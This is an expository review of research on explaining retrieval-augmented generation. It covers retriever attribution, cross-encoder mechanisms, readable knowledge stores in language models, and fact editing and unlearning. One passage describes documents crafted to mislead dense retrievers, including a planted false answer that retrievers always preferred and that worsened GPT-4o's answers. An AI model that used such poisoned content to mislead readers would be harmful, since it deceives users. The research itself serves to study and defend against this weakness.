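RAG-E applied Integrated Gradients to two dense retrievers, DRAGON (110 million weights) and Snowflake's Arctic Embed 2 (568 million). Nouns and proper nouns made up over 70% of the most highly credited words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. On PopQA, a set of short questions about named people, places and works, the more highly credited half of the document's tokens contained 99.11% of the question's words for DRAGON and 29.68% for Arctic Embed 2.

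They conclude that dense retrievers still rely heavily on keyword overlap. The figures support that conclusion much better for DRAGON than for Arctic Embed 2. A preference for nouns is also weak evidence of keyword matching, since nouns carry much of a passage's meaning.

The problem is clear in one of their examples, where the question was "Who is the author of And did those feet in ancient time?" The retriever returned passages about the pharaoh Amenhotep II and a passage about football. The reference lists of the Amenhotep passages cite a book with "Ancient Times" in its title, and the football passage cites an article called "Best Feet Forward". The generator replied that the documents did not contain the answer, then named William Blake anyway, presumably from its weights.

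Dense retrievers can also match a question to a document that uses different words. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that "volatile" raised a document's score even when the question did not contain the word. In a retriever trained further on a specialist subject, relevant terms that were absent from the question, such as "treatment" and "rehabilitation", contributed more to the score than before.

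*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) examines a different component, an evaluator that scores retrieved documents and can trigger a web search if the scores are low. Yalavarthi used SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution to the score by masking different combinations of tokens. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", "Henry" added 0.150 to the score of Feilden's Wikipedia article. When the question was paired with a text about mitochondria, the same token subtracted 0.280. A correct document about who directed *Titanic* got a low score, and the first part of the film's name lowered the score most.

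Yalavarthi interprets the evaluator as a detector of matching names that works badly for unfamiliar kinds of name. He chose only nine cases and says the pattern should be tested on larger samples, but his other results fit it. For 88.3% of a set of school science questions, which rarely name a person, the evaluator rated the documents as ambiguous.

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence because they change one feature of a document at a time and don't depend on a theory of how the retriever works internally. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents for 250 questions. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did, repeated it, put the relevant sentence first or left out surrounding text. When two documents differed only in whether the first sentence contained the answer, the retriever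 DRAGON tended to score the one with the answer higher, but this effect was often weaker than the others.

Fayyaz and colleagues then paired documents that matched these preferences but lacked the answer with documents that contained it. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeated the game's name and said that reviews were mixed. The other said that Ubisoft published it, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Dragon+, the version of DRAGON used in RAG-E, scored the document with the answer higher in 1.2% of such pairs. The best of the eight retrievers did so in 8.0%.

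These pairs were designed to mislead retrievers, which do much better on ordinary searches. Dragon+ got a recall of 0.74 for its top ten results when it searched 2.7 million passages for answers to real questions. But an attacker can also write documents that mislead retrievers. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers preferred that document every time, and GPT-4o answered less accurately with it than with no document.

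### Looking for the rule inside the network

Integrated Gradients might show that the retriever chose the railway entry because of the word "capital", but it would not show whether the retriever treated the word as meaning a city or money. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this objection to word-level explanations in general and propose explaining a score by shared concepts instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it most.

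The method found three features shared by a question about Marx's account of profit and a passage from Marx: capitalist employment and wage labour, surplus value and capitalist profit, and prices, wages and income distribution. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found only vague ones, such as "detailed explanations of concepts".

Two of the three Marx features, however, were inactive in the passage's own vector. They appeared only in vectors that a small extra network had derived from it to imitate the vectors of a summary, a statement of the passage's uses, and a set of questions and answers. To test whether such features matter to the real retriever, Cai and colleagues erased the corresponding directions from the original document vectors. Similarity to the question fell on all seven datasets, and by more on average than when they erased the same number of features found by the ordinary method.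 This supports the features as a set but doesn't establish that each description is accurate.

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism that computes relevance. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) used activation patching to find attention heads (the separate units of an attention component) that detect repeated words and pass this information to the relevance score. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) later identified heads that reflect another rule from BM25, that each further repetition counts for less.

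*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) gives the most complete account of how an entry is chosen. It traces how a small 12-layer cross-encoder, a re-ranker that reads the question and the document together, computes its scores. Thirteen attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, compare question words with document words and count near-synonyms as partial matches. The model's table of word vectors contains a direction that tracks how rare each word is. Four heads in a late layer combine the matches with word rarity, much as BM25 multiplies a word's count by its rarity.

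Lu and colleagues tested the account by changing a word's value along the rarity direction. Making "computer" look rarer generally raised the score of a document that just repeated that word. They also wrote the mechanism as a simple linear formula. Across groups of questions from 12 datasets, the formula's scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's, compared with 0.46 for BM25's scores.

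So the main part of a rule that seems unreadable can turn out to be largely understandable. The result may not apply to dense retrievers, which encode the question and the document separately, or to much larger models. The formula also leaves part of the score unexplained, and Lu and colleagues did not study the feed-forward components, where facts learned in training might influence the ranking.

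### When the generator relies on a different entry

Explaining the ranking matters less if the generator relies on passages the retriever ranked low. RAG-E tested for this by pairing its two retrievers with three generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B). It used 200 questions from PopQA, 100 from QAMPARI, where each question has several answers, and 100 from TREC CAsT, a set of conversational searches. Each generator received ten short passages, and RAG-E estimated each passage's contribution to the answer with Shapley values, which compare the generator's output across different subsets of the passages.

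The contributions were close to all-or-nothing. A few passages mattered a lot and the rest hardly at all. Randl and colleagues therefore designed their alignment measure, WARG (Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator), to sort passages into used and unused. A passage counts as used if its share of the total contribution is more than one and a half times an equal share, so above 15% when there are ten. If $h$ of the $n$ passages count as used, and $\bar{r}$ stands for an average retriever score, then

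$$\text{WARG}=\frac{\bar{r}_{\text{used}}-\bar{r}_{\text{unused}}}{\bar{r}_{\text{top }h}-\bar{r}_{\text{other }n-h}}$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap, which occurs when the generator uses exactly the $h$ passages the retriever ranked highest. Suppose five passages have retriever scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the generator uses one of them. If it uses the first, WARG is (5 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 1. If it uses the third, the used and unused passages both average 3 and WARG is 0. If it uses the last, WARG is −1.

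To check the measure, the researchers filled half of the prompt with random passages. WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76 when the retrieved passages came first and between −0.15 and −0.49 when the random ones did. This separated the two cases more clearly than ordinary correlation measures did. A high WARG does not guarantee a correct answer, but answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI.

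The paper also counts how often the retriever's top passage fell outside the three that contributed most to the answer:

| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 76.5–77.5% | 72.0–74.5% | 40.5–41.5% |
| TREC CAsT | 34.0–40.0% | 32.0–35.0% | 45.0–47.0% |
| QAMPARI | 23.0–28.0% | 16.0–21.0% | 38.0–41.0% |

Each range covers the two retrievers. The reverse failure, in which the passage that contributed most was outside the retriever's top three, ranged from 15% to 83% and was again most common for Llama and Qwen on PopQA. The paper's headline figure of over 70% therefore describes only those two generators on that dataset.

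If the retriever's ranking were unrelated to how much each of ten passages contributed to the answer, its top passage would fall outside the three largest contributors 70% of the time. The PopQA results for Llama and Qwen are close to that. Poor retrieval is unlikely to be the whole reason, because both retrievers put a relevant passage first for more than 80% of these questions. Some passages came from the same Wikipedia page, so several may have supported the same answer. The generators may also have been able to answer some questions without the passages, in which case no passage would contribute much and the order of their contributions would be mostly noise.

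### Following a path of triples

A knowledge graph offers a different kind of explanation. It stores facts as triples and links those that share an entity, so a system can return a chain of facts that leads from the question to the answer. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, describe a recent system of this type. It works in five steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion weights breaks the question into short statements with placeholders. "Where is the arena stadium of the team whose mascot is Clutch the Bear?" becomes "X's mascot is Clutch the Bear" and "X's arena stadium is Y".
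2. A second model of the same size turns the statements into triples that use the graph's own names for relations.
3. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of the graph, marks the entities most likely to matter.
4. A search looks for real triples that match the planned ones. A candidate's score is the cosine between its vector and the planned triple's vector, plus 0.5 if it lies in the marked part of the graph.
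5. Another language model reads the triples that the search found and writes the answer.

A person can read the plan before the search begins, whereas a dense retriever produces no readable plan. When someone asked which airport to fly into for Rome, the first model rephrased the question as "Rome's nearby airport is X", the second chose the graph's relation for nearby airports, and the search returned Ciampino and Leonardo da Vinci–Fiumicino. If the plan had specified airlines instead, a person reading it could have spotted the mistake immediately.

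The path shows less about why the search chose one triple over another. Yu and colleagues give the example "What European Union country is home to the capital city of Brussels?" The plan specified a country contained by the European Union, but the graph linked the two through a different triple, which lists Belgium as a founder of the Union. That triple's cosine similarity with the planned one was only 0.64, but a bonus from the graph neural network raised its score to 1.14, and the search selected it. A reader can see that Belgium is a founder and that Brussels is its capital, but the search chose the first fact by comparing vectors and adding a neural network's estimate of importance. The search also returned a path about France and Paris, which the final model had to reject.

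The approach works well on questions built around Freebase, a public knowledge graph. With GPT-4o writing the answers, STEM's top answer was correct for 90.9% of questions in WebQSP and 74.1% in the harder CWQ. GPT-4o alone got 61.8% and 38.2%. But the planning models have to be trained on the structure of a particular graph, and Yu and colleagues say this limits their use on other graphs.

Their error analysis on WebQSP shows that the path does not always explain the answer. The retrieved triples and the answer were both correct in 83.01% of cases, and in 4.12% the triples were correct but the answer was wrong. In 7.34% the triples were wrong but the answer was correct, so about one correct answer in twelve came with a faulty path. The plan was wrong but the answer was correct in 5.91% of cases.

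Yu and colleagues attribute most of these lucky cases to the parametric memory of the model that writes the answer. Some may instead occur because a path that differs from the reference path can still support the same conclusion. When parametric memory is the cause, the user gets a correct answer and a clear chain of facts that the model did not use to reach it.

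## Language models built to take their facts from a readable store

An ordinary language model with a store attached can still answer from the facts that training put in its weights, as STEM probably did in most of its lucky cases. Several research teams have therefore changed the model itself. Some build the lookup into the network's layers. Others train the model to fetch facts as it writes, with less pressure to memorise them.

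### Triples inside the attention components

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) gave a store of triples to Llama 3 8B, a pretrained 32-layer model, without changing its original weights. The triples enter through the attention components. At each token position, attention computes a query, a key and a value from the incoming vector. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into attention weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. This lets the vector for "capital" pick up information from "Uganda" a few words earlier.

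KBLaM supplies extra keys and values that come from the store. For the triple Uganda, capital, Kampala, a sentence encoder turns the phrase "The capital of Uganda" into one vector and "Kampala" into another. Small trained matrices convert these into a key and a value for every layer. With $M$ triples in the store, the output at position $n$ of the question is

$$\tilde{y}_n=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(\tilde{w}_{n,m})\,\tilde{v}_m+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(w_{n,i})\,v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(\tilde{w}_{n,m})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(w_{n,i})},\qquad \tilde{w}_{n,m}=\frac{\tilde{q}_n^{\top}\tilde{k}_m}{\sqrt{D}}$$

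The sums over $i$ are ordinary attention to the words of the question, and the sums over $m$ add attention to the triples. The vectors have $D$ components, and a tilde marks the parts that KBLaM adds.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Uganda and the store holds three triples. At one position, the exponential of the score is 12 for Uganda's capital, 2 for Uganda's currency and 1 for Kenya's capital, and the words of the question add up to 5. The total is 20, so the value vector made from "Kampala" gets a weight of 12/20, or 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

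The question's tokens attend to the triples, but the triples do not attend to each other. Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention because the table of attention weights is a rectangle. The order of the triples makes no difference, and an operator can replace one by encoding it again without changing the others. The computation and memory required grow in proportion to the number of triples, so the team could fit more than 10,000 on a single processor. The combined weight of that many triples would overwhelm the question. KBLaM therefore multiplies their combined weight by $100/M$, where $M$ is the number of triples and 100 is the largest number used at once in training.

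The training data came from 120,000 invented triples, and the team held back another 15,000 for testing. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT to write descriptions that had little to do with the names, so "Posh Poodle" is a line of organic teas. A model couldn't guess that from the name or have learned it from the web, so a correct answer from KBLaM must have come from the store. That doesn't follow for Kampala, which Llama 3 already learned about in training.

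Gao and colleagues would not call this knowledge explicit, because the network receives only vectors. The vectors also lose detail. Wang and colleagues warn that KBLaM may fail to reproduce exact names and numbers. When they tested it on triples from emails at the energy company Enron, its answers kept the meaning of an entry but often changed the wording and details. So the model could give a wrong date even when the store contains the correct one.

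### Attention weights as an explanation

The weights in the formula seem to explain the output, since they set each triple's share of it. Wang and colleagues averaged them over the 32 attention heads of the 15th layer. In a store of ten triples, a question about one entity put the most weight on that entity's triple, and a question about two entities put high weight on both of theirs. In a larger test on invented triples, the right one got the highest weight most of the time. When the question and the store used different names for the same thing, such as "Euler's Building" and "Euler's Edifice", KBLaM's attention picked out the right triple more often than BM25 did.

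Wang and colleagues conclude that the triples with the highest attention weights are supporting evidence for the answer. But their test measured whether the model attends to the triple the question is about. A model could attend to the right triple and still take "Kampala" from its own weights. One could check this by keeping the key for "The capital of Uganda", replacing its value with the vector for "Entebbe", and seeing whether the answer changes.

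Another difficulty is that attention in layers other than layer 15 identified the right triple less accurately. In the early layers, the vectors hardly differ from one triple to the next, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these vectors work more like an instruction to use the store. When the team added triples only at every tenth layer, the model stopped refusing questions that the store could not answer. This suggests that the triples influence the output in ways that the attention weights at layer 15 do not capture. Even within layer 15, a triple's effect depends on its value vector and on what later layers do with it, as well as on its attention weight.

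Attention also becomes less accurate as the store grows and its contents get less familiar. In *AtlasKV*, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) trained KBLaM for 20,000 steps, as its inventors did, and tested it on the Enron triples and two more varied collections, Pes2o and CC. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right triple had the highest attention weight.

| Triples in the store | Enron | Pes2o | CC |
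|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 3.6 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

This comparison probably understates KBLaM's accuracy. Huang and colleagues were presenting a rival system, and they used a different sentence encoder from the one in KBLaM's main experiments, a choice that Wang and colleagues had found affects accuracy. The invented triples used for training also covered only three properties (description, objectives and purpose). When Huang and colleagues trained on more varied triples, the figures for 10,000 triples rose to 27.3% on Enron, 47.3% on Pes2o and 61.8% on CC. Even at 61.8%, an auditor who read only the top triple would read the wrong one more than a third of the time.

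### A bank of short texts

*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps its entries as text in a memory bank that all the model's layers share. The bank has one million entries, each a sequence of up to 16 token numbers that software can turn back into words. "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" would easily fit in one entry.

Comparing a query with a million keys at every layer would be slow, so ExplicitLM builds each key from two halves. It has two lists of 1,000 half-keys, and pairing every item in one list with every item in the other gives a million keys. If the query also consists of two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$, its score for the key made of $c$ and $c'$ is

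$$q^{\top}k = q_1^{\top}c+q_2^{\top}c'$$

The model therefore has to score only 2,000 half-keys, and it combines the best of each list into a shortlist of 16 entries. This method is called product-key search.

Next the model has to pick one of the 16, and a hard choice is awkward for training. A small change to the scores usually leaves the choice as it was, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust them. ExplicitLM uses a standard solution called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives entry $i$ the probability

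$$p_i=\frac{\exp\left((s_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left((s_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine between the query and the entry's key, $g_i$ is random noise that makes the model try different entries, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how concentrated the probabilities are on the top-scoring entry. The model uses only the entry with the highest probability, but training adjusts the weights as if the model had used a blend of the entries, weighted by their probabilities.

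Selecting a single entry at each lookup makes a model easier to audit than KBLaM, which averages thousands of vectors, because a log could list each selected entry in words.

Text decoded from the bank may not always mean anything. Yu and colleagues filled 20% of the bank with facts from Wikipedia and froze them. Training can rewrite the other 80%, which they intend for grammar, associations and other patterns. They describe this kind of knowledge as hard to put into explicit form, so it would be surprising if it turned into 800,000 clear phrases of up to 16 tokens. Software can decode any sequence of token numbers into text, including meaningless text. The training objective rewards entries that help prediction, resemble the query and differ from each other, and an entry can do all three without being readable. Yu and colleagues quote no learned entry in the paper's text and report no test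 of whether people can understand such entries, so their claim that people can read the bank is well supported only for the frozen 20%.

### Hits, correct answers and the ideal entry

Yu and colleagues compared ExplicitLM with a standard model that had no bank. In object prediction, the model gets a subject and a relation and has to name the object. In relation reasoning, it gets two entities and has to name the relation between them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

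| Training examples | Object, standard | Object, ExplicitLM | Relation, standard | Relation, ExplicitLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.86 | 28.42 | 38.27 | 70.02 |
| 25,000 | 22.16 | 63.12 | 79.99 | 87.85 |
| 50,000 | 30.23 | 73.90 | 83.80 | 90.41 |
| 100,000 | 56.80 | 80.94 | 91.91 | 92.73 |

The team took all the test facts from frozen entries and kept them out of the training data, so the bank contained every answer, while the standard model had to rely on general patterns it had learned. The large advantage in object prediction suggests that the bank supplied many of the answers, though some of the gain may come from the bank making the network bigger. The standard model's score of 7.86% is odd, because Yu and colleagues describe a choice between the right object and five wrong ones, and random guessing would get about 17%. Either the scoring was stricter than they describe or the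 standard model had not yet learned the task.

To see whether the model uses what it fetches, Yu and colleagues measured how often at least one layer fetched a relevant entry in relation reasoning. With 100,000 training examples, this happened for 71% of the correct answers and 23% of the wrong ones. With 10,000 examples, the figures were 71% and 22%. The researchers regard this as confirmation that successful retrieval directly contributes to performance.

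A correlation like this can also arise if some questions are easier than others. A question about a common relation with familiar names may be easy both to look up and to answer without a lookup. If the hit rates apply to the same questions as the accuracy figures, ExplicitLM trained on 10,000 examples was right about 88% of the time with a hit and 46% without. At 100,000 examples, the figures are about 98% and 83%, and the standard model did almost as well as ExplicitLM overall.

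Yu and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. In layers 1 and 3, where hits were most common, they replaced the model's top-ranked entry with the ideal one, the entry most relevant to the correct answer. Accuracy in object prediction rose from 70.87% to 74.49% for the model with 50,000 training examples and from 79.12% to 81.00% for the one with 100,000. Nothing else about the model changed, so the fetched entry must affect at least some answers.

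However, at 100,000 examples, supplying the ideal entry removed only about 9% of the errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that longer training teaches the model to compensate for poor retrieval. But the model still gets 19% of the questions wrong when two of its layers receive the ideal entry, so it may also be bad at using what it retrieves. To help settle this, researchers could supply a false entry, such as one that gives Entebbe as the capital of Uganda, and measure how often the model repeats it.

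### Writing the lookup down

A model that learned its facts before it was given a store can always answer from its weights instead. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Their large memory language model (LMLM) writes a short query whenever it needs a name, date or place, and a database returns the value.

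The training text had to contain such queries, so GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these how to annotate a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the annotated text has a query for his birth date, followed by the date the database would return. The same process produced the database of 54.6 million triples.

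The model then learned to predict this text token by token in the usual way, with one exception. If $R$ is the set of tokens in the returned values, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\notin R}\log p\left(x_t\mid x_{<t}\right)$$

The training loss leaves out the values returned from the store, so the model is not penalized for failing to predict them. For example, it is trained to write the query "Uganda, capital" and to continue sensibly after "Kampala" is returned, but not to predict "Kampala" itself.

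Of the four designs, LMLM leaves the most complete written record. A person can read the query, the triple that matched it and the value the database returned. The matching is less transparent. The model may word a relation differently from the database, so the system compares sentence vectors and accepts the best match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.6. A query about Uganda's colonial capital might match the triple for its present capital, but a reader could see the error by comparing the two wordings in the log.

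Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs with up to 382 million weights. They tested the largest on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a reference source supports, and on T-REx, a set of 11,615 statements with the last word or phrase missing. The largest LMLM scored 31.9% on FactScore, compared with 14.0% for a standard model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large. On T-REx, it scored 58.1% and the standard model scored 52.0%. With the database switched off, the LMLM's scores dropped to 12.8% on FactScore and 38.5% on T-REx.

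The store can hold only facts that fit into a triple about an entity, a restriction that ordinary RAG does not have. In a comparison of models with about 355 million weights, a standard model with retrieved Wikipedia articles scored 75.8% on T-REx and LMLM scored 58.7%, although LMLM did better on the biographies.

Written queries also work in larger models that have already learned many facts. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to query YAGO, a public knowledge graph with 109 million facts. Each of 99 relations has its own token, so the model cannot query a relation that the graph lacks. If a lookup finds nothing, the system inserts a failure marker and the model continues from its weights. A reader can therefore tell whether a value came from the graph. On PopQA questions about little-known entities, the 8-billion-weight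 model scored 80.63%. When every lookup failed, it scored 27.23%, about the same as the original model (27.31%). When the researchers replaced the stored facts about selected entities with false ones, the 4-billion-weight model gave the false answer 96.1% of the time.

The log shows the source of a value the model looked up, but not of the rest of the sentence. In the test passages for YAGO, lookups supplied 22% of the tokens, and the model had to produce the rest. If the model wrote "Uganda moved its capital to Kampala in 1950" and looked up only "Kampala", the log would correctly trace that word to a triple but show no source for the false date.

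### A query in the model's hidden state

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a vector to make lookups more accurate. The model triggers a lookup by producing a special marker. The system then uses the model's hidden state at that point, the vector from its last layer, as the query. It finds the closest key in the store and inserts the corresponding text, which the model works into its sentence.

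Each value in the store is a short piece of text copied word for word from a training document and linked to that document. The values do not have to form triples. Co-LMLM's store has about 240 million entries from the same Wikipedia corpus that gave 145 million triples for the team's rebuilt version of LMLM. The keys are hidden states too. After training, the researchers ran the model over the whole corpus and saved the vector at every point where a fact begins. When a user asks for Uganda's capital, the query should resemble the vectors from places in Wikipedia where "Kampala" comes next.

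To train the queries, another model wrote a question for each fact in the training text, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" If $f_i$ is the hidden state where fact $i$ begins and $q_i$ the vector of its question, part of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(f_i^{\top}q_i/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\left(f_i^{\top}q_k/\tau\right)}$$

This loss term is low when a fact's vector is much closer to its own question than to the other questions in a batch of $B$ pairs. Another term does the reverse, comparing each question with all the facts in the batch. The rest of the loss trains the model to predict text and, as in LMLM, excludes the inserted values.

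When the query is no longer text, a reader cannot see what the model was searching for. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a model asked who directed *The Photo* retrieved the name of the cinematographer Philip Tannura and then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published in Québec. The reader can see that the retrieved text is wrong, but not whether the query was about the film and got a bad match or was about photography from the start. Feldman and colleagues think the word "Photo" caused the retriever's error, which is plausible, but a written query would have provided direct evidence. Because training places queries and questions in the same space, finding the questions closest to a hidden query might recover its approximate wording.

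The entries also contain less readable information than triples. Retrieved values in the paper's examples include "1920" and "monthly". A person reading the entry "1920" can't tell what happened that year, because that information is in the vector key, which only the model can use. To check the fact, a person has to open the source document. An LMLM triple for this example, which concerns a film, would give the film's title, the relation and the year together.

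Co-LMLM's hidden query finds the right entry much more often than a readable one. For comparison, the team trained LMLM-Asker, which writes out a full question before each lookup. With 360 million weights and the same training data, LMLM-Asker scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with one undisputed answer each, while Co-LMLM scored 21.7%. On TriviaQA, the scores were 15.4% and 36.9%. Writing out a query also took about 13 times as long as forming a hidden one. Some of the accuracy gap may be specific to small models, which have trouble writing good questions.

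Feldman and colleagues contrast their store with memories made of learned vectors, where training determines the contents, such as the one in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng and colleagues, January 2026). Feldman's group writes that such memories can improve a model's predictions but are "not directly inspectable or editable". An operator who wants to correct a fact in KBLaM can at least edit the triple and encode it again. A learned vector has no source text to edit, so the operator would first have to work out which vectors hold the fact. ExplicitLM's learned entries fall in between, since they decode into words, though the words may not make sense.

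### Switching the store off

The best evidence that Co-LMLM relies on its store comes from blocking the marker that starts a lookup, which forces the model to answer from its weights. The table gives the scores, in percent, of the models with 360 million weights that learned only from Wikipedia:

| Test | Standard model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
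| PopQA, rare entities | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

When the researchers removed the store, almost all the correct answers on SimpleQA Verified disappeared. This is much stronger evidence that the answers depended on the store than a correlation between retrieval hits and correct answers would be, but it does not show which entry was responsible for a particular answer. A reader can check the inserted text for that, and an error analysis suggests that the model usually follows it. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Co-LMLM made 45 mistakes. It fetched the wrong text in 32 cases, failed to look up the relevant fact in 12, and retrieved the right answer but failed to give it in one.

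On T-REx, by contrast, the store gives Co-LMLM hardly any advantage over the standard model, and Co-LMLM still scores 27.4% without the store. Some facts probably remain in the weights. Claude Opus 5 checked a sample of the annotations for the team and found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, which the model would have learned to predict like any other text. Guessing also contributes to the score, because some T-REx statements are easy to complete. For example, "actor" is a reasonable way to complete "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ___", even for someone who has never heard of him.

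A model that scores low with the store off may still have facts in its weights. Co-LMLM was trained to start a lookup wherever a fact belongs, so blocking the marker puts it in a situation it did not encounter in training, and it may fail to produce facts stored in its weights. Zhao and colleagues examined memorisation in LMLM more directly by tracking how well a model predicted the returned values as it trained on invented biographies. Its predictions improved quickly with ordinary training but stayed poor when the loss excluded those values. The researchers nevertheless acknowledge that LMLM keeps some factual knowledge in its weights.

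All of these results come from small systems. Co-LMLM and LMLM each have fewer than 400 million weights. KBLaM and the largest KARLA model have 8 billion, but KBLaM's store held only thousands of triples. Yu and colleagues do not state the size of ExplicitLM. A version of Co-LMLM that also learned from 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That score is impressive for a model of its size, but the benchmark measures what models know without looking anything up, and the two models it was compared with are now old.

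Ordinary RAG is a fairer comparison. Feldman and colleagues gave retrieved Wikipedia passages to a standard model with the same size and training data as Co-LMLM. The standard model scored higher on TriviaQA (42.5% against 36.9%) and T-REx (86.4% against 54.5%), while Co-LMLM scored higher on SimpleQA Verified and PopQA. Adding RAG to Co-LMLM raised its score on all four tests.

Nobody has yet shown that a model as large as the leading ones would depend on its store to the same extent. There is a small hint of the difficulty in the T-REx results with the store off, where the version trained on the web text scored 33.3% and the version trained only on Wikipedia scored 27.4%. A leading model trains on trillions of tokens, in which a fact like Uganda's capital appears thousands of times, and each mention that the annotators miss gives the model another chance to memorise it.

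## Whether correcting or deleting an entry changes what the model says

Switching off a whole store can show that a model needs it, but not that a particular answer came from a particular entry. To test that, someone can change the entry and ask the question again. If a model answers "Kampala" because it looked up the triple Uganda, capital, Kampala, its answer should change once an operator deletes or rewrites that triple. The test also matters in practice because many people keep facts in a store so that they can correct mistakes and remove private information. The alternative is to change the weights, so judging the results for stores requires knowing how well that works.

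### Rewriting facts in the weights

ROME, which overwrites a fact in one feed-forward layer, succeeded almost every time in its inventors' tests. Its successor, MEMIT, can change many facts in one batch. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods can correct models' actual mistakes. They collected questions that each model had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the model and asked again. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the mistakes, compared with success rates of about 96% in earlier papers.

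Much of the gap comes from how the earlier papers scored the answers. One of the questions was "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. In the older tests, the researchers fed the model the right answer as it went along. A model that began with the wrong first name would still receive "Horacio" before they scored it on "Coppola". They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid anything false that the model would have added. Yang and colleagues let the model write freely and had another language model judge the result. These are the percentages of successful edits:

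| Method and model | Older scoring | Realistic scoring | Realistic scoring, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 2 7B | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 92.9 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |

ROME and MEMIT did better than the 38.5% average, which includes a method that scored 1.2%. But the researchers made each of these edits on a fresh copy of the model. When they made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate dropped to about 10%.

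*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap with MEND, which trains a second network to work out the weight changes. After 1,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 51.5% of the time, but it wrote the new answer without also writing the old one only 1.8% of the time.

An edit may make a model give a new answer without teaching it the new fact. Suppose someone edits a model to say that Uganda's capital is Jinja, and it then also completes "The capital of Uganda is not" with "Jinja". The edit has only linked the word to the prompt. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions like this and concluded that most of the apparent success of editing came from such shortcuts. However, language models can mishandle negation without any editing, so the edits may not have caused all of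 these errors.

Editing a model's weights can also have harmful side effects. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which such edits worsened a model's biases against some demographic groups and amplified misinformation.

Removing a fact from the weights is no easier, because related facts remain. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model loses the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone can recover the deleted fact by asking about the other two. A model can also infer that Fuji is a volcano from entries about its crater if an operator deletes only the entry that says so from a retrieval database.

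### The TOFU unlearning test

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, compares ways of making a model forget. It has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. A model learns all the pairs and then has to forget some, in this case the 5% that cover ten of the authors.

The benchmark compares the result with a reference model that never learned about those ten authors. Forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models on the deleted questions (a p-value above 0.05). A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

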